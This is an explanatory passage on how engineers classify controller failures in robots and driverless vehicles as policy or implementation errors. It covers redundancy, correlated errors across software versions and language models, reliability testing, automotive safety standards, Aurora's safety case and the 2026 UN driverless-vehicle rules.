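The same problem arises when robots grasp objects. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a robot that has to wash a cup but closes its gripper without securing it. They note that a missed grasp is an outcome that could result from an outdated position estimate, an unsuitable grip or late execution. They also distinguish an attempted grasp from a confirmed one, since a closed gripper may be empty. If the robot's sensors could have shown that the gripper was empty, but the robot treats the attempt as a success and moves its empty gripper to the sink, it makes a policy error, whatever caused the miss.

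The form of the command affects how easily a controller recovers. After a command such as "move 2 cm left", any shortfall can carry over into the next movement. A command to move to a fixed position lets the arm keep correcting until it gets there. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark of faults in robot setup, includes a model that gives fixed positions. Calibration faults lowered that model's success rate only from 97.6% to 96.8%. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the models compared may differ in other ways.

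An implementation error can also leave a controller in a situation it cannot handle. In another test, Jo and colleagues temporarily locked one of the arm's joints. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy completed its task after the release, even though the arm was working again. Where the task was still possible, these later failures were policy errors.

### A planner above a motion policy

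Many robots have layered controllers, in which a planner might give the instruction "pick up the cup by its handle" and a learned motion policy turns this into joint movements. If the gripper closes beside the handle, this is an implementation error for the planner, because the instruction was sound and the layer below did not carry it out. It is a policy error for the motion policy, which selected the wrong movements, and the motors executed them. Both classifications are correct because they concern different controllers, and for the robot as a whole, it is a policy error.

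*LIBERO-RIG* tests the layers separately. When the researchers completely corrupted the arm position reported to a learned model, its success rate stayed at 97.0%, probably because the model located the arm by camera. They then added the same noise to the position estimate used by the controller that moves the arm, and an error of 2 cm cut success from 96.0% to 47.0%. The resulting motion errors are implementation errors relative to the learned model, but the controller below it acted on a false reading, as MCAS did.

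A planner can still make a policy error by issuing an instruction that sounds reasonable. If its records show that the motion policy often drops wet glasses, an instruction to carry one across a stone floor is a policy error when a safer option exists. The same reasoning applies to a car whose controller has data showing that its brakes are weak.

Specialists do not always agree on where one layer ends and the next begins. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) examines the work needed to run a shared model on a new robot. For each of 21 systems or groups of methods, three researchers independently judged at which stage most of that work remained. All three agreed on only 10. Most disagreements were about whether the work lay in matching the model's outputs to the robot's controls or in the physical contact that follows.

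### What the verdicts depend on

The table lists the change in each case that would alter the verdict.

| Case | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| False sensor reading | Policy error | Treating the pilots as the controller |
| Bit flip in the network | Policy error | Treating the chip as equipment outside the controller |
| Wet road | Policy error | A loss of grip that gave no warning and that the designers did not have to allow for |
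| Brakes known to be weak | Policy error | A loss that the controller could not have detected |
| Lost command, not repeated | Implementation error followed by a policy error | No feedback to show that the command was lost |
| Planner and motion policy | Policy error by the motion policy | Assessing the planner alone |

How to classify the 737 MAX, the bit flip and the layered robot depends on where engineers draw the controller's boundary. A wider boundary includes more parts, so more failures count as wrong commands. Engineers can choose the boundary to suit the question, but they have to use it consistently. For example, a company uses two different boundaries if it counts the motion policy as part of the controller when it advertises the robot's abilities, but as part of the machinery when the robot drops something.

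The cases of the weak brakes and the lost command should be judged by what the controller could have detected from its sensors and records. This includes measurements it ignored, since ignoring them would otherwise excuse the error. Judging by hindsight would be too strict, because investigators know after a crash that the brake line was leaking, while the controller's sensors and records may have shown no sign of it.

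Designers also have to state which disturbances the controller must withstand, because a general promise of robustness is too vague. Jo and colleagues tested a version of their policy made robust to disturbed commands with other researchers' methods. With locked joints, it succeeded 47.5% of the time, no better than the original policy. Sometimes designers introduce the disturbance themselves. Xie and colleagues studied bit errors because lowering a chip's voltage saves energy but makes its calculations less reliable. If designers run a robot at lower voltage, its network has to tolerate the errors they expect.

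### Is the distinction only a convention?

Since the verdicts depend on choices that people make, a critic could argue that the distinction is nothing more than a convention. The argument runs as follows:

1. Engineers judge a command by a model of what can happen after it.
2. The model can include the command's own failure as one of the possible outcomes. A model of the car might state that full braking normally gives 6 m/s² and occasionally 3.6 m/s².
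3. Once the model includes this outcome, weak braking is one of the expected results of the command. No implementation error remains, and the only question is whether the policy allowed for the risk.
4. The modeller can do the same with any failed command, whether the cause is a leak, an oil patch or a lost signal.
5. The physical events are the same whether or not the model includes them.
6. Whether a crash involves an implementation error therefore depends only on how someone wrote the model.

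These steps look natural in reinforcement learning. Wan and colleagues use the field's standard description of an environment, which has no separate term for a broken part, so they have to represent a failed command in the probabilities of moving between states. Jain and colleagues treat failed commands similarly in their truck problem.

Conversely, a critic can classify every bad choice by the network as an implementation error by treating the designers' intention as the command and the network as the equipment that carries it out.

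Most of the argument is sound, and the verdict on the wet road relies on it. But the conclusion is too strong, because changing the model does not change which repairs would have prevented the crash. In case A of the braking example, the command came late, so a policy that brakes on time would have prevented the crash, but new brakes would not. In case B, the brakes were too weak for any command to prevent the crash once the obstacle was 45 m away, but working brakes would have prevented it. Changing only the policy or only the brakes would test these claims, and the results will be the same whichever model is used.

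A new policy could prevent case B only by acting earlier, for example by never driving faster than 18 m/s in case the brakes are weak. Every car with that policy would then drive more slowly because of a leak in one car, which a mechanic could fix. Adding the leak to the model therefore moves the work from the people who maintain the brakes to the people who design the policy.

Jo and colleagues found that how much a better policy can recover depends on which joint of the arm is locked. When they locked the joint that mainly raises and lowers the arm, every method they tried had a success rate of zero, and many of the tasks had become physically impossible without repairing the arm. With a different joint locked, their correction method raised the success rate from 37.5% to 56.1% by issuing better commands.

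The critic can answer that responsibility for repairs is also a convention, and that more than one team can often prevent the same failure. But two repairs can still differ in what they protect, whoever makes them. Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report* describes how Boeing redesigned the way the angle-of-attack sensors work with MCAS after the crash. Replacing the faulty sensor would have helped that one aircraft but left the rest of the fleet dependent on a single reading.

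Bit flips are a more serious problem for this reply. Classifying the fault as a policy error might lead engineers to retrain the controller, which would not remove the fault. Hardware engineers can instead add error-correcting memory, and software engineers can add a range check. To assign the repair here, engineers need to record the physical cause as well as the class.

A policy can also be expected to handle only some failures. If the model of the car includes total brake failure at any moment, no speed is safe when there is an obstacle ahead that the car cannot steer around, and Jain and colleagues' definition would find neither a reckless driving policy nor the brakes at fault. To judge the policy, the designers have to leave some failures out of the model, and other engineers have to make those failures rare enough to ignore.

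## Why failure rates and redundancy suit hardware better than policies

Engineers have to show that brake failure is rare before they can leave it out of the model they use to judge a policy. They can measure how often a brake fails and fit a second one in case it does. Both methods work less well for a policy, because hardware failures are often random while policy errors are mostly systematic.

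A random fault, such as a worn seal, appears in one copy at an unpredictable time, whereas a systematic fault is present from the start in every copy made the same way. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), point out that software does not wear out or break and its faults are present throughout its life. The same is true of a trained network, whose weights don't change unless someone retrains it or a hardware fault corrupts them.

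The argument for treating the two differently runs as follows:

1. Copies of a physical part fail at a rate that engineers can measure by running many of them.
2. Separate copies fail almost independently, so the chance that two fail together is the product of two small numbers.
3. A policy error recurs whenever the condition that triggers it recurs, in every copy that meets the condition.
4. A measured failure rate and a spare copy therefore cannot carry the safety case for a policy.

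### Measuring how often a part fails

Suppose a manufacturer runs 1,000 brake actuators for 1,000 hours each and 10 of them fail. The estimated rate is one failure per 100,000 hours. This estimate assumes that the actuators are interchangeable and the failure rate is steady, which is reasonable for mid-life parts from a well-controlled production line. It is less reasonable for worn parts, a bad batch or conditions outside the test. Starliner's thrusters failed partly for reasons they all shared.

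Engineers can also design a part to reach a chosen failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this works because physical parts usually respond smoothly to an identifiable stress. A rod built for twice its expected load will rarely break under the expected load. Software has no such margin, because a small change in input can change the output completely. Its failures come from particular combinations of events, and there may be no single stress to guard against.

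Even for hardware, nobody can measure the lowest failure rates directly. Butler and Finelli consider a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. At that rate, the expected wait for one failure is 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Engineers therefore measure the failure rates of the parts and use them to calculate the rate for the whole system, normally assuming that the parts fail independently.

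### Two actuators and a shared cause

Suppose a car has two brake actuators, either of which can stop it alone, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a year. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same year is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 100 million.

Now suppose that 5% of each actuator's failures have a cause that disables both, such as contaminated brake fluid. The chance of losing both becomes

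0.05 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.95 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶, or 5 in a million.

That is 500 times the first figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. The second actuator still helps, since a car with only one would lose its brakes 20 times as often. A third adds almost no protection if the same cause disables all three, as the table shows.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance of losing both of two | Chance of losing all of three |
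|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a trillion |
| 0.01% | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 5% | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Designers can keep the share of common-cause failures low by separating the redundant copies. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that physical faults are independent in computers with separate chassis and power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding. They add that nobody can prove or test this independence. Engineers would have to examine tens of thousands of actuator failures to confirm by observation that only 0.01% have a common cause.

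Engineers search the design for common causes of failure and remove the ones they find, but they sometimes miss one. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Engineers therefore have to build independence into hardware, and that independence does not extend to a design flaw that the copies share.

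### Copies of a policy

If a policy brakes too late, two computers running it on the same sensor readings will both send the brake command too late. The second computer protects the car against a broken chip in the first, but not against the error in the policy.

Copies of the same policy sometimes act differently, because some policies choose partly at random and because separate cameras give two computers slightly different images. One computer may then brake in time when the other does not. This helps in borderline cases, but much less if training never included anything like an overturned lorry, because both copies then have the same gap.

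An obvious remedy is to give each computer a different policy. Software engineers have tried the equivalent, called N-version programming, since the late 1970s. Separate teams write programs from one specification, and a voter passes on the majority's output. Butler and Finelli calculate the benefit for three programs that each fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two or more programs fail together about 3 times in a trillion runs. For programs that run once a second, this is about 1 chance in 100 million per hour. They calculate that without independence, the hourly chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

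### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson designed their experiment to test the independence assumption. Students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, wrote 27 programs from a single specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, check them against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million new tests and compared their results with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests.

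Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests if their failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

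Many of the mistakes came from the difficulty of the problem. One condition required the program to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. A program can do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher is an unlikely explanation. The student with the most experience of real-time programming made several of the same mistakes as other students.

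Knight and Leveson caution that their result concerns one problem and may not extend to other programs. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the main finding. Littlewood and Strigini conclude from such experiments that separate versions improve reliability, but by much less than if the versions failed independently.

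Two versions can fail together even if their designers share no misconception. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the input is more likely to be hard and the other version is more likely to fail too. Suppose 1% of driving situations are hard, and two policies each err, independently of each other, in 10% of the hard situations and in no others. Each policy then errs in 0.1% of all situations. If their errors were independent across all situations, both would err in one situation in a million. Instead, both err in 1% × 10% × 10% of situations, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

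Different versions can still help detect errors. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, where two different programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, and the crew could land safely without it. Such a comparison catches an error in either program but misses one that both make in the same way.

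### Errors that trained models share

Separately trained models can also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined hundreds of models and found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the companies have disclosed no link between the models. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. If that holds for controllers, designers cannot expect errors to become less correlated as their policies improve.

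*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured how shared errors affect majority voting. When models answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always produce that answer. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

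Both studies tested language models on written tasks, so their figures do not apply to driving or flying. Two driving policies may share fewer errors if they come from companies that use different sensors and recordings, and more if they started from the same pretrained model. Designers who want to rely on a second policy would have to measure how many errors it shares with the first.

The question has become more practical because language models can now write the extra versions. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, reports that cost was a major obstacle to the method, since N versions cost about N times as much as one, and that people have begun to experiment with it again now that programs are cheap. Versions written by one language model, or by several similar ones, could well contain the same mistakes.

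Testing can expose shared errors but cannot rule out rare ones. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who took this as proof that the programs fail independently would calculate a failure rate of 3 in 10 billion hours for the voted system, over 300 times too low.

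### How much failure-free operation a claim needs

Engineers can avoid the question of independence by testing the complete system. If it fails at a steady rate λ per hour, the probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−λ*t*). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ, they need a run so long that a system with that rate would get through it only 5% of the time. This gives

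*t* = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ.

The failure-free run therefore has to be about three times as long as the average interval between failures that the engineers want to claim.

Kalra and Paddock applied this method to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. If deaths do occur, estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

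Aviation sets a much stricter target. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours for civil airliners, though the requirement excluded software faults. Demonstrating that rate by operation alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. The target is reasonable because, even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of at least one such failure at about 10% over the 30-year life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

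Waymo reports that its driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated. But that distance is enough only if there are no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. The calculation also uses a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which covers every kind of road and vehicle in the United States, while Waymo compares itself with human drivers on surface streets in the cities it serves. If the human death rate on those streets is lower, the fleet needs more miles to show that it matches it.

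Cars have already driven enough miles to measure the rates of more common events. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. These rates are good evidence about the car as a whole, but they include crashes that other drivers caused and do not separate policy errors from implementation errors. They also leave out bad choices by the policy that did not lead to a crash.

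Finding and fixing errors does not shorten the test much. Frequent faults tend to be found first, and the rest can be extremely rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one. They argue that operating a safety-critical system can build confidence in a repair only through another long run without a failure. The same problem arises when a company retrains a driving policy, because the earlier miles were driven with different weights.

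Engineers usually have some prior evidence, such as design reviews or experience with similar products, which can reduce the amount of testing they need. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, without such evidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. By their calculation, an engineer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim an even chance of a million failure-free hours must practically have believed the claim before testing, and that belief needs its own evidence. A December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, describes later work that adds prior confidence to Kalra and Paddock's calculation and allows for changes to the car or its use. According to the post, strong claims are still hard to prove.

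### Does a policy have a failure rate?

One objection is that policy errors also have a rate, because a policy may respond the same way every time its triggering condition occurs, but the condition itself arises by chance. Suppose a car brakes late only when a stopped vehicle appears just beyond a crest, and it meets this situation once in 50,000 hours. A passenger has no reason to treat that error rate differently from a brake's failure rate.

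Butler and Finelli accept this point. They describe software as either correct or incorrect, but model its failures as random because its inputs are random. If each input has a probability *p* of triggering an error, the probability of at least one error in *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the formula an engineer would use for a part that might fail each time it is used. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Waymo's injury figures show that a rate can be measured for a complete driverless car, so policies do have failure rates.

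A policy's measured error rate holds only for the version and operating conditions that produced it. If a car that mishandles stopped vehicles beyond crests moves from a city where it meets one every 50,000 hours to a hilly city where it meets one every 500, its error rate rises a hundredfold although nobody has changed the policy. Brake failure rates also vary by place, but an engineer who knows how heat and load affect a brake can correct its rate for a mountain road. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to characterise the equivalent stress that an environment puts on software. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised a similar concern about Waymo's record, which comes entirely from pre-mapped urban roads.

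An average failure rate can also hide how errors cluster. Take 1,000 cars that each drive 3,000 hours a year. If brakes fail once in 50,000 hours on average, the fleet would have about 60 brake failures a year, spread across the year if they are random. A policy error with the same average rate could cause all 60 failures on the morning of the first snowfall. Emergency services would find 60 failures in one morning much harder to handle, and a spare computer running the same policy would not prevent any of them.

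The objection therefore weakens the conclusion of the original argument but does not overturn it. Engineers can use a measured rate to support a moderate claim about a fixed policy in conditions like those of the test. They cannot reach one failure in a billion hours by adding copies of the policy, as they can with well-separated hardware, and they cannot test for long enough to observe such a rate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at its most demanding safety level, but also recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

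## How standards and safety cases divide the work

The car industry has two main standards for the safety of automated functions. ISO 26262 deals with systems that malfunction, and ISO 21448 deals with systems that cause danger although no part of them is faulty. Each standard covers some implementation errors and some policy errors, so developers who organise their safety cases along the same lines also split both kinds of error between the two parts.

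### Malfunctions and insufficiencies

ISO 26262 defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list the malfunctions a function could have and rate the danger of each on three scales, described in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026). Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive), exposure to the situation from E1 to E4, and controllability from C1 (simple to control) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). A table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL).

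Adding the three numbers gives the same result as the table. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C, and 10 means D, the strictest level. Any lower total is labeled QM, for "quality management", and the function is not considered safety-critical. Brake failure in a driverless car in city traffic would probably score 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. Automation tends to raise the total, because a car without a driver has nobody to control a malfunction.

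These ratings concern departures from what the designers intended. According to the introduction to ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022), the older standard, ISO 26262, assumes that the intended function is safe. In Case A of the braking example, the specification puts the braking point 15 m too close to the obstacle, so the car brakes exactly as specified and still crashes. ISO 26262 does not address this crash because there was no malfunction.

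ISO 21448 covers crashes of this kind under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It attributes them to two kinds of functional insufficiency. The specification may be inadequate, as when an incomplete rule for following distance lets a car with adaptive cruise control drive too close to the vehicle ahead. Or the technology may not perform well enough, as when a sensor's range is too short. An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The system's poor accuracy is the insufficiency, and the circumstances that led it to misread the sign are the triggering condition.

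ISO lists three typical causes: a function that cannot perceive its surroundings correctly, one that handles varied inputs or conditions poorly, and a decision-making algorithm that behaves unexpectedly. It adds that these matter particularly for machine learning. A trained policy can have any of these weaknesses even when its chip, code and wiring have no faults.

To finish the work, the developer sets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre, and then a validation target, such as a number of test hours without hazardous behaviour. For severe accidents, the test can take too long to be practical, as Kalra and Paddock described.

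### Why the standard does not call an insufficiency a fault

Under the broad definition used in dependable computing, a badly set braking rule is a systematic fault. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but it treats the two separately because they require different measures.

Engineers look for ordinary software faults by comparing a program's behaviour with its specification. When the specification itself is wrong, this comparison finds no discrepancy, and the more faithfully the program follows the specification, the more reliably it goes wrong. Engineers then have to look for situations the specification doesn't cover, including ones nobody has yet thought of, and ISO 21448 has a separate clause for these unknown scenarios. To fix the problem, developers can modify the function, restrict where the car may use it, or hand control to a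 person. These remedies change the specification, or the conditions in which it has to hold, rather than repair a departure from it.

This is a reasonable defence of separate methods, but it does not show that a hazard belongs to only one standard. ISO describes the two standards as complementary and says engineers may draw on both when they write requirements. Its overview of hazards lists the car's surroundings, including weather and electromagnetic interference, under both.

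### Four combinations

The standards classify hazards by whether something departed from its specification. The distinction between policy errors and implementation errors depends on whether the controller gave the wrong command or the command had the wrong effect. Both kinds of error occur with and without a departure from specification.

| | Policy error | Implementation error |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction (ISO 26262) | A chip fault corrupts a calculation, and the controller decides not to brake | An electric brake actuator seizes after a correct command |
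| Functional insufficiency (ISO 21448) | A planner misjudges the gap in traffic and merges too soon | The brakes work as designed but are too weak for a wet slope |

The brakes in the last cell need some arithmetic. Suppose they deliver 6 m/s² on a dry, level road, and the designers have assumed that figure everywhere. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity takes away about 1 m/s². If water on the brake discs also costs a fifth of the braking force, the car slows at

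0.8 × 6 − 0.98 ≈ 3.8 m/s².

The car then needs about 52 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it cannot stop before reaching an obstacle 45 m ahead. Every brake part meets its specification, and the controller commands full braking at once. This is an implementation error because the car does not slow as the design assumed. ISO lists "limited actuation" among its examples of a performance insufficiency.

A company cannot leave the policy entirely to its SOTIF team, because chip faults are a matter for functional safety. The evidence that the policy is protected against them comes from error-correcting memory and similar measures.

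Some hazards fall outside the table. ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic systems, so it does not cover a leak in a purely hydraulic brake line in itself, although the leak is clearly an implementation error. An attack that blocks the brake command also falls outside the table, and is covered by a third standard, ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity.

ISO 21448 does distinguish between command and effect. It models a vehicle as sensing, planning and acting, and has separate clauses for verifying sensing, planning algorithms and actuation, followed by one for the integrated system. The merging planner belongs under planning and the weak brakes under actuation. A developer who files results by clause can therefore separate policy errors from implementation errors, at least where planning is a separate component.

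### Aurora's safety case

Standards set out what a developer should consider, and in the safety case the developer argues that the result is good enough. Aurora, an American company that develops driverless trucks, has published the upper levels of the framework it uses to build its safety cases. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five branches support this claim, and *Autonomous Vehicles* (Beuse, 2024), a talk by the company's chief safety officer, gives the number of claims under each.

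| Branch | What it has to establish | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation | 239 |
| Fail-Safe | It is acceptably safe when there are faults and failures | 45 |
| Continuously Improving | The company evaluates and resolves the safety issues it identifies | 57 |
| Resilient | The vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | 79 |
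| Trustworthy | The company itself is trustworthy | 40 |

Proficient holds 52% of the 460 claims and Fail-Safe about 10%, but these shares don't measure the relative amount of work on policy errors and implementation errors. Claims vary in size, and some of those under Proficient don't concern driving. For example, claim G1.4.1.4.2, quoted in Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021), requires that only qualified operators have access to the vehicles and their keys. The branches also follow the line between the two ISO standards more closely than the line between the two classes of error, so the slope that defeats a sound set of brakes would belong under Proficient.

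One of Beuse's questions for the safety case is whether the truck can safely navigate the roads it will travel on. Answering it requires showing, among other things, that the truck responds properly to a vehicle stopped in its lane. Dangerous versions of this situation are rare, so road driving supplies few examples. Aurora fills the gap with simulations of three kinds of events: those its trucks have encountered on the road, rare ones that it varies to make more examples, and ones its trucks have never encountered, which it builds from a list of collision types kept by the US road safety agency, NHTSA. To vary the stopped-vehicle scenario, engineers move the vehicle, put cones on one or both sides, add moving traffic and change the curve of the road. In each run, they compare the truck's response with the minimum they expect.

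Aurora calls the results product evidence. It also asks for process evidence, such as internal audits, that the engineers produced the results with enough rigour and independence. Both kinds of evidence concern the policy and do not show whether the real truck's brakes match the simulated ones. If they do not match, a truck that passes every simulation could still hit the stopped vehicle.

A suitable claim to follow on the Fail-Safe branch, described in *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023), is that the system can respond to a detected fault by bringing the truck to a minimal risk condition, such as parked on the shoulder. Aurora includes this claim only in the safety case for trucks with no operator aboard. When an operator is aboard, Aurora argues instead from how it hires, trains and certifies that person. Beuse's talk lists redundancy and backup plans among the kinds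 of evidence, and both fit this claim.

One of Beuse and Lieu's examples is a tyre blowout. The company needs evidence that the truck detects the blowout and that the remaining tyres, brakes and steering can still bring it to a controlled stop. It also needs evidence that the truck chooses a sensible place to stop, since braking hard in the middle lane and drifting across traffic to the shoulder can both be worse than continuing slowly to the next exit. Choosing where to stop is a matter of policy, so it calls for the same kind of simulated scenarios as the stopped vehicle, run again with a blown tyre. A policy trained only on intact trucks may do badly in them.

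The fail-safe claim also depends on the system detecting a fault. The system can detect a blown tyre from the truck's motion or a dead camera from the missing images, but a braking rule that reacts too late gives no such sign. Fail-safe arguments therefore mainly cover hardware failure, and there may be no further defence against a policy error that the Proficient branch misses.

In January 2024 Aurora reported that, by its own measure, it had completed 93% of the safety case for the Dallas–Houston route. Such a figure shows how much of the argument the company has finished but not how strong the argument is, and the hardest claims may be in the last few per cent.

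### An argument for a controller that keeps learning

Aurora's safety argument concerns a vehicle whose behaviour changes when the company releases a new version. Bragg and Habli consider a harder case, a controller that keeps learning while in use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that a classical safety argument is largely settled once engineers have validated the system against fixed requirements, and remains so until the next design change. A controller that learns on the road may undergo the equivalent of a design change within minutes.

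Bragg and Habli therefore tie their claims to whether the system is running as configured, changing its behaviour or retreating to a fail-safe state. Together the claims have to guarantee at least minimum safety at every moment, even if the system loses some functions. For the running configuration they expect evidence from verification and validation, some of it gathered while the system runs.

The practical difficulty is knowing when to stop learning and retreat. Accident statistics arrive too late, so Bragg and Habli want leading indicators, which are warning signs that the system is drifting towards an unsafe state. Choosing them requires some understanding of how the controller makes its decisions, which is hard to get from a neural network. Retreating can also be dangerous. In their example, a car might keep control until it has slowed enough for a human driver to take over, because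 an immediate handover would be riskier.

They also warn against restricting what the system may learn as a precaution. A controller that is never allowed to do anything wrong in training can fail to learn which actions are safest, and tight constraints commit the system to the designers' idea of safety, which may be mistaken. They suggest letting it learn in simulation, where its errors hurt nobody, but acknowledge that the simulation will differ from the real world.

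Unlike Aurora's framework, the argument has no branch for broken parts. Its fail-safe state is for when learning cannot continue safely, so a leaking brake line would have to be covered by one of the other claims. This omission matters for a learning controller because policy errors and implementation errors can contribute to each other. Suppose a leak gradually weakens the brakes and the controller learns to brake earlier. The adjustment is sound, but it hides the leak from anyone who watches only for late stops. If the brakes then weaken suddenly, the car has lost the safety margin that an early repair would have kept. A safety case for such a system needs a claim that the controller reports what it is compensating for, and neither published argument contains one at the levels described here.

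### The rules in late 2026

Regulators have settled on the safety case as their main requirement. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules have two versions because countries belong to two treaties. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists them as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185.

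The technical regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. Each member country decides through its own procedures how much of the regulation to adopt into national law. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations, though the text may still influence American regulators. Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. As of early December 2026, it is not yet in force. Under the notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months, so the deadline is the end of January 2027.

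The draft technical regulation addresses policy errors in broad terms. Sidley quotes requirements that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the system detect and respond to relevant objects and events, but there are no numerical thresholds. The manufacturer must define the conditions in which the system may operate, support its safety case with simulation, track tests and road tests, and monitor its vehicles once they are in use. Under a proposed revision to the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the system should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and it is left to manufacturers to explain how they apply that comparison.

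Implementation errors get similar treatment. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records an amendment, proposed on 10 June, that would have manufacturers document how each driving feature responds to failures, whether through fallback operation, redundancy, diverse systems or the removal of some automated functions. The amendment sets no failure rate for the brakes or the computer.

Rules without numbers place a heavy burden on whoever assesses the safety case. They also go against the 2023 advice of Beuse and Lieu, of Aurora, that regulators should not make safety cases compulsory because companies would then write them to satisfy an inspector instead of to find their own mistakes. Aurora has an interest in lighter regulation, but the worry is fair. Part of the UN's answer is to check more than the document. Sidley describes periodic independent audits of the manufacturer's safety management, and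 a power for authorities to demand demonstrations or further tests.

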